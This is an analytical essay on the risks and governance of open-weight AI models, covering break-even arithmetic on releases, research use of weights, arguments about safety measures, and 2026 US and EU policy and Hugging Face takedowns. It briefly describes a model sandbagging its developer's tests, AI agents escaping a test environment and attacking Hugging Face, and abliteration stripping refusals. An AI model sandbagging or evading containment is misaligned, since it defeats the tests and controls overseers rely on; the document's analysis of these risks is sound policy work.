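Let *D* be the expected deaths from publishing, *N* the number of people alive and *F* the share of them that AI is expected to kill later. The releases pay for themselves, in lives, if they cut the later risk by at least

r = D / (F × N)

With Greenblatt's figures, *F* × *N* is 20% of 8 billion, or 1.6 billion people. One year's 100,000 deaths are 0.00625% of that, so publishing would break even if it lowered the expected share of humanity killed by the same proportion, from 20% to 19.99875%. An equal rise would add 100,000 expected deaths to the first 100,000.

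The threefold gap in his arithmetic hardly matters here, because a cut of 0.002% instead of 0.006% is just as far beyond anyone's ability to measure. The estimate of the later risk matters much more:

| Share of humanity AI is expected to kill | Expected deaths | Cut that offsets one year of releases | Cut that offsets five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 0.006% | 0.03% |
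| 1% | 80 million | 0.125% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 12.5% | 62.5% |

Someone in the bottom row should oppose the releases unless open models are extraordinarily useful for safety. Greenblatt agrees that accepting the deaths probably wouldn't make sense if he expected people to handle future risks reasonably well. Two people who agree on everything about a model can therefore disagree about releasing it because one is much more worried about later risks. Anyone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will need even less safety benefit to justify a release.

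### Why nobody can check it

Both the benefits of outside research and the harms of open models could easily exceed the 0.006% bar. Greenblatt notes that open models help outsiders make AI more capable in general, which he thinks is probably bad. A commenter on his post added that a country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a leading model, might be able to retrain an open one for its own purposes.

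Suppose research and public awareness cut the later risk by 0.03%, while the spread of ability raises it by 0.02%. The net cut of 0.01% saves 160,000 people, more than the 100,000 the releases kill. If the two percentages are swapped, the later risk rises by 0.01% instead, and the releases kill 260,000 people in total. Nobody has yet observed anything that could distinguish these two cases.

More data won't settle the question either, because there is only one history to observe. If the risk were simply a 20% chance that everyone dies, a conventional trial would need about 16 billion histories with open releases, and another 16 billion without them, to detect an effect of the break-even size.

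The number of deaths from bioweapons is also a guess, but helping amateurs make pathogens clearly won't save lives. That is a reason to give these deaths more weight than the break-even calculation does, but not to ignore the larger risk. If takeover really has a 30% chance, small influences on it matter more than almost anything else. People can at least examine whether the two benefits exist.

### Who studies the largest open models

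One commenter thought Greenblatt had overestimated the research benefit. The commenter wrote that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, the leading open models of the time, and instead worked on much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If so, developers could keep the largest models closed and preserve most of the benefit by publishing good small ones. Small models would also take longer to become dangerous, and filtering biology out of them would drive away fewer customers.

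A respondent predicted that researchers would move to bigger models as the tools improved, but saw a substantial chance of further open releases "basically not mattering".

Researchers certainly need weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned popular open models, and found 258 that used them in ways requiring the weights. They sorted the uses into eight kinds:

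- Five are possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with another.
- Fine-tuning a model and examining its insides mostly need the weights, because the access that companies sell is so limited.
- Prompting works on any model, and the 137 papers on closed models contained little else.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings about AI models from two years of a leading machine-learning conference. It shows the same divide, with closed models accounting for almost none of the findings that came from intervening on a model to see what changed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models.

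None of this shows that researchers need the weights of the largest models. Most of the open models in Miller and colleagues' sample had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, accounts for 49 of the 258 papers. The sample also wasn't limited to safety research, and it ends before R1 came out. Much of the best evidence on corrupted models comes from small models too, such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama that Hu and colleagues trained on wrong answers.

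The commenter's claim is now slightly out of date, however. Casper and colleagues say R1's release made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and they cite two examples from 2025. CrowdStrike ran R1's full weights itself when it found that the model wrote insecure code for Tibetan users. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals, which outsiders can't do to Claude, though that experiment mostly measured a danger that GLM-5.3's release had created.

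Results from small models can also be misleading. The unfaithful summaries that Zahraei and colleagues studied were a much bigger problem in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than in the 8-billion-parameter version. A researcher with access to only the small model would have thought the problem was minor. Even the 70-billion-parameter model is only a tenth the size of GLM-5.2, which few university laboratories could afford to retrain.

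So the research benefit is real, but most of it seems to come from models well below the frontier. The extra benefit of publishing the strongest model is smaller and has little evidence for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, reports that many researchers, policymakers and companies are starting to see openness as good for safety, but the spread of that view doesn't show how much the largest models contribute.

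### What people learn from a release

There is less evidence for the second benefit, public awareness. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which Interconnects ranked third in the world, behind one closed model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a newsletter essay about the launch, includes an apology to people in AI safety for having been unfair to them. Greenblatt hopes for this kind of change of mind, but the essay is evidence of it in only one person.

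Others drew a commercial lesson from the launch. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treated it as a threat to American companies, whose customers were already moving to cheaper Chinese models. People who learn about AI from such coverage may want their own country to build faster. Greenblatt speculates that lost revenue could have a different benefit, slowing the leading companies by reducing investment, though a government alarmed about losing to China might replace the money.

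People learn about AI from closed models too. The attack on Hugging Face showed what AI agents can do without supervision, and OpenAI had not published the weights of the models responsible.

### The commenters' other objections

Several readers disputed Greenblatt's estimate of deaths. One thought 0.1% was too low. Another suggested it was too high, pointing out that terrorists already have cheap ways to kill large numbers of people and seldom use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but answered that probabilities this low require only a small number of slightly competent attempts.

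One reader suspected that pandemics leave societies less able to think clearly. If so, a wave of bioterrorism would kill people and also damage the world's judgment just when it had to deal with powerful AI. This is a serious objection because some of the harm would then fall on long-term survival, where a change of 0.006% is enough to cancel the benefit.

A different worry was that a dangerous model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on its developer's tests. The developer would then publish it as safe, and copies could spread beyond anyone's control.

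Another commenter dismissed the debate as self-serving. AI companies and employees with large shareholdings all seem to agree that open models mean mass death, the commenter wrote, and governments once used similar arguments against encryption. The suspicion is fair when a company makes the argument, but it is a weak objection to Greenblatt, who concludes that the releases are probably worth it.

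### What would change his mind

Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful once models could do any of several things, such as speed up AI research, perhaps by making progress in methods 1.5 times as fast, or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also thought the case against publishing would be stronger once models could significantly accelerate development of new bioweapons.

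It is unclear whether open models have reached the first of these thresholds, because the main published tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 measured hacking rather than research. The best open models trail closed ones at hacking by only about four to seven months. If the lag is similar for research, an open model could pass this threshold within a year of the first closed one.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from their test environment, but surviving on their own would also require computers, money and a way to avoid being shut down. An agent built on published weights would not have to steal its own weights first.

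The third has also changed. Anthropic says it can no longer rule out that its recent models would help a skilled person do dangerous biological research. Those models are closed, but the same lag applies.

Greenblatt also said that the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. There has been less progress on this, and the access schemes that OpenAI and Anthropic expanded in 2026 were mainly for people who defend computer systems. Miller and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to keep access narrow, because fuller access exposes their secrets.

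He guessed that large companies and governments would probably stop publishing models before they became this capable, though he said this wasn't certain. By July 2026, according to Axios, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. His guess looks weaker now than it did in 2025. The case for publishing also looks weaker by his own conditions, because the abilities he feared are closer and the research benefit still comes mostly from smaller models.

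### The charge of "safety theater"

Greenblatt's second benefit depends on the public taking AI risk seriously. Some people who share his fears think visible censorship makes the public take it less seriously. They call this censorship "safety theater", meaning that it looks protective but protects nobody.

When a company blocks a rude joke or a picture of a celebrity, critics say, it calls this safety but is mainly protecting itself from lawsuits and bad publicity. Blocking also leaves the model itself unchanged, so people may believe a system is safe when its faults are only hidden. And people who see enough silly refusals labeled "safety" will dismiss the whole field, including work on the risk of human extinction. Open-source developers, who might otherwise have helped, are especially likely to do so.

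The proposed remedies are modest. A company should restrict as little as it ethically can and prefer to leave material out of training rather than block it afterwards. When it refuses something for legal reasons, it should say so. Researchers should also use different words for preventing offence and preventing catastrophe.

Critics reply that some visible blocks prevent abuse. For example, people once manipulated a chatbot meant for discussing remote work into making violent threats. The critics also doubt that anyone is fooled, since most people who enjoy these tools already know they can do harm. The evidence that refusals damage the reputation of safety research is mostly a few hostile social media posts, and people who work on bias and people who work on extinction were quarreling long before the refusals began.

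*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects separating the two kinds of work and argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, whether the harm is misinformation or something worse. That is compatible with the most useful remedy, honesty about motives, because a company can take bias seriously and still admit that its lawyers wrote a particular rule.

The word "theater" fairly describes refusals in a published model if the developer presents them as protection against determined criminals, but it doesn't fit the classifiers that blocked Anthropic's simulated hacking operations.

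### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), which applies even to safeguards that work. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher, and a fall that would have broken her ankle would kill her instead.

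Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure is certain. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because those don't become more dangerous over time.

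For example, suppose a failure after *t* years kills 10,000 × 2^*t* people. If safety measures delay the first failure from year two to year ten, the number of deaths rises from 40,000 to 10.24 million. The measures would then save lives on average only if they also had more than a 99.6% chance of preventing failure altogether.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever be nearly perfect, because it depends on fallible regulators, programmers and off-switches. They also argue that each step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas a powerful system needs no precision to do damage. Even if protective and destructive powers grow together, they expect the balance to fluctuate, and a late lapse in protection will be worse than an early one.

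But the example stops at the first failure, and the world wouldn't. A climber with a broken ankle stays on the ground, while an industry that has killed 40,000 people may carry on and kill 10 million later anyway. Call the later toll *L*. If safety work would cut *L* by a share *s*, and an early accident would frighten people into cutting it by a share *a*, then withholding safety saves lives only if

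a − s > 40,000 / L

which is about 0.4% when *L* is 10.24 million. The question is then whether a disaster would do more for later safety than safety work does. As with Greenblatt's sum, a small and unmeasurable difference decides it.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. If a terrorist is going to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack to succeed will then be a bigger one. They agree but reply that nobody can be sure the AI catastrophe is coming regardless, and that AI that looks safe might attract money and bring the catastrophe sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated.

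On the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Cappelen and colleagues' argument simply assumes its conclusion. Another said it overlooks a pause, the safety measure that many campaigners want most. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise is false of it. Even a reader who found the argument excellent noted that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to make AI safe. If so, withholding safety measures won't keep AI from becoming more powerful.

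It is also doubtful that safety measures are certain to fail, though layers of safeguards are less reassuring than they might seem. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will fail together once in a thousand times if they are independent, but once in ten if the same weakness causes every failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven general ways safety techniques could fail and warns that these failures may be highly correlated. Such correlation would make failure more likely than the number of safeguards suggests, but not certain.

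The argument also doesn't support uncensored models. It is against whatever lets developers build more powerful AI, and published weights help many people do that. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the possible policy consequences, and few supporters of open models would welcome either.

### Waiting for an accident

In a related paper, *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider ways humanity might survive AI, including a permanent ban on dangerous research. Preventing small accidents could make such a ban less likely, because people who never see harm grow complacent.

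In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is probably wrong to expose people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come. Even an accident might not build support for a ban. Companies could call a small accident a technical glitch, and a large one could come too late. There may be no useful accident if a dangerous system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about lost jobs to build support, though this approach has its own risks, including authoritarian politics.

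Some of the people most worried about extinction also reject the hope for a helpful disaster. In *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore writes, "I will never hope for a disaster." *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any AI clumsy enough to cause a survivable disaster will be much weaker than the kind that could kill everyone, so people may learn the wrong lesson from the disaster.

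Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to work hard for a ban when an accident happens. This position removes most of the conflict with ordinary safety work, since a campaigner can try to prevent accidents and still have a bill ready in case one happens. As Sterri and Skjelbred point out, it would be hard to use an accident to argue for safety after doing nothing to prevent it.

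## What governments and model hosts ask of published models

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable AI models, and by December 2026 the US Congress was considering several more. Most of these rules apply before a developer publishes a model. Once people have downloaded the weights, a government can fine the developer and a hosting site can delete its own copy, but neither can do much about the copies on other people's computers.

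### The letter of 24 July

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to matching the best American models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appeared on Microsoft's website.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Perplexity were among the first to sign. OpenAI and Google initially held back but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic didn't sign. Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies had signed by 2 August, and Microsoft put the total at more than 270 the next day. Signatories include Hugging Face, EleutherAI and many companies that mainly use AI, such as Uber and Spotify.

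The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want the government to help startups and researchers get computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

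They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works better for phishing than for pathogens, because the first demonstrated harm from a pathogen could be an outbreak.

The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it looks. In *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the safety benefits of having many people inspect software mostly don't apply to model weights. Seger and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2023.

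### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weights models to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous abilities.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Publishing weights makes little difference to this, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company secretly trains for the army. His second fear is that people will use AI in cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models won't do what people intend. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed models here, but he argues that stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to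 launch such attacks.

He instead asks for tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Whether a model passes a safety test depends largely on how the testers treat refusals. Suppose an open model and a closed one both contain the knowledge needed to make a dangerous virus, and both refuse to explain it. A tester who examines them as released would pass both. A tester who removes the refusals first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would fail the open model but might pass the closed one, since outsiders can't alter its weights. The second test is more realistic, but for the strongest models it could work like a ban on publishing until somebody finds a safeguard that lasts. Amodei can honestly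 oppose a ban and favour testing, but supporters of open models have good reason to ask which test he means.

He also rejects the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can settle only part of this one, because they can measure how much a model helps an attacker but not how quickly factories can make a vaccine.

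### Who would profit

Both sides have money at stake. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that its largest customers are trying to depend on it less. Replit, a software company that signed the letter, builds on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* adds that Microsoft and Google sell access to models through their services.

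Action against distillation would benefit Anthropic by making its cheap Chinese rivals harder to build. The Decoder also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei denied seeking a ban on open weights in general, but a narrower restriction would be consistent with his denial.

### The European exemption and its limit

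The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has fewer requirements for open models than for closed ones. The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. A developer that publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free licence is exempt, but must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data.

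The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Their developers must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

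C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so *C* is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well over the line. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴, only a third of the threshold, although R1 was a leading open model when it came out.

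The threshold is based on how much computing went into a model, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous the model is. The European Commission can also add a model to the group because of its abilities, but only after someone has noticed them.

People who remove a model's refusals are usually exempt from these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as the developer of a new one only if the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that, even for a model as large as GLM-5.3.

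Companies that sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice agree to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The code's examples include filtering the training data and holding back the weights at first. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined to sign.

Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers and ask them to withdraw or recall a model. To comply, the developer of an open model can delete its own download page but can do nothing more.

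### Three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold, so Llama 3.1 would fall outside it. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Lawyers cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) think that a federal draft borrowed from all three states.

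The California law applies to both open and closed models and doesn't forbid either kind of release. In practice it requires less of developers who publish weights, because a company can report only the incidents it knows about.

### The order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers shouldn't build into their models' answers. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else.

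The order therefore concerns the censorship of opinions and political facts. It wouldn't change whether a model will explain a nerve agent or help with a cyberattack. Its demand for truthfulness fits the evidence that training a model on false answers can make it less honest elsewhere. But a government that judges which answers are neutral can also push developers towards its own views.

Some members of Congress want to go further. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would require audits of "high-risk" AI systems for discrimination against political views. The federal draft that Hendrix discusses would order a study of censorship and of "jawboning", where officials pressure companies informally instead of passing a law.

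### The FRONTIER Act

That draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, in June 2026. It would have applied to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that they would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through certain uses or actions of a model.

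Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into several bills. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July.

Mowshowitz was discussing this bill when he wrote of a law that in practice puts "zero restrictions on open models" and expensive requirements on closed ones. His complaint was mainly about the people he was answering, who thought the bill would kill open source. He argued that no law can let anyone publish any model and also prevent catastrophes. He admitted that he hadn't yet read the bill properly. "Zero" would be too strong if the bill kept the draft's revenue threshold, because that would cover Meta, which publishes weights. But the threshold would exclude a small company with a very capable open model.

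The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in an emergency. Mowshowitz notes that it applies only to models running on a company's servers. Open models would be exempt because nobody can build such a switch into published weights.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The first version would have replaced the states' frontier safety laws. The new one would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

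*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest, by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working in September on a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies.

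The power to block an open model is useful only if the regulator acts before the model is published. The Democrats won both houses in November, so these ideas may do better in the new Congress. But bills that haven't passed when it meets in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Washington and the Chinese models

American officials had not restricted Chinese open-weight models by late November, despite months of discussion. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists options they had considered since 2025, including sanctions on Chinese developers, security warnings, and liability for American companies that host the models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that vague legal risk would be enough to scare off many businesses. He also warned that frightening the big cloud companies would send startups to less reputable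 providers.

Open models have escaped some scrutiny that closed ones receive. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their newest models for government review. On 4 August the White House told American companies that the programme would not include Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Amodei, who wants both open and closed models tested. He accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to some because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

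In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Such a rule might embarrass Airbnb, but it would not stop a criminal from using the same model in private.

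The government did act on chips. A rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify who is using their computers, as ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) explains. The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, but it doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

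### What Hugging Face removes

Hosting sites can act faster than legislatures. Hugging Face's content policy forbids material that is designed to damage or break into computer systems or that attempts to "generate malicious code", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to reduce the risk that it could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The company can delete content and close accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

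The policy is easiest to apply to ordinary malware. In 2026 someone copied the page of an OpenAI model and added a program that stole passwords and other data from people who ran it. The fake page showed about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, a number that was probably inflated, before Hugging Face disabled it (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). One of six related malicious pages was labelled as an uncensored model.

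A working uncensored model is a harder case because it can write malicious code, but the person who removed its refusals may have wanted it for fiction or for testing a company's defences. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 such models in July. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it as abliterated for offensive hacking. In November it still hosted another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, who claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The site also still hosted another uploader's version of GLM-5.3, whose description said it was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests.

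Hugging Face didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. If the name was the reason, an uploader could comply by choosing a less provocative one. But how someone advertises a model is some evidence of what they want it for. GitHub says publicly that it considers how a project is set up and marketed when judging tools that make sexual or extremist material (GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools*). It allows research into malicious software because defenders learn from it (GitHub's *Active malware or exploits*). Hugging Face also has reason to be cautious about banning models that can analyse attacks, because it needed one after its break-in.

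Hugging Face has less excuse where the harm is clear. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, including consent to how people's identities are represented. Yet when Civitai, another hosting site, banned models that imitate real people, its users organised to save them by copying them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* covers a later case involving tools for making fake pornography of teenage celebrities. It reports that a Hugging Face spokeswoman said the company was always looking for content that broke its rules and asked for reports of it.

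Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves, but that offering the resulting models to everyone is different. George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which had signed the July letter, called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

Removing every copy of a popular model is difficult even on one site. If a host has a 90% chance of finding each of ten copies, its chance of finding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Removing only some copies may still deter casual users.

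### What each policy can enforce

The options differ most in what they can do once a model is public.

| Policy | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before publication | A regulator can delay or block the release | It can fine a developer that cheated |
| Staged release | The developer can watch how people use the model and withdraw it | It loses both powers at the last stage |
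| Duty to filter training data | Inspectors can check the data and the model | The missing knowledge stays missing until someone trains it back in |
| Removal by hosts | The host can screen uploads | It can delete its own copies |
| Liability for use | The threat of punishment may deter people | Courts can punish those whom the police identify |
| Structured access | The company can check users and monitor them | The weights stay private, so it keeps these powers |

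A test is valid only for the model tested, and other people may train the published weights further. Testers can allow for this by further training the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they have to guess how much money and skill later users will have.

Staged release is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. A delay of several months, with early access for defenders, would help them much more than Z.AI's two-week delay with GLM-5.3. It would also give the company several months of exclusive sales, so critics would want an outside body to set the release date.

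Requiring developers to filter dangerous material out of training data is the only policy here that protects copies nobody can monitor. It suits dangerous biology, where an inspector could check a developer's filtering by trying to teach the model the missing material and measuring how much effort that takes. It would do little about hacking, because that material is much harder to filter out.

Liability works better against companies than against anonymous users. A cloud provider that runs an altered model for paying customers can be identified and has assets at risk, so a law could require it to screen requests just as the developers of closed models do. That would restore some safeguards on use by people who can't afford their own hardware. People with enough computing power could avoid this screening by running the model themselves.

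Structured access keeps the most control over a model, but the government can use that control too, as it did when it blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department blocked the model with an unpublished letter, and that access returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.
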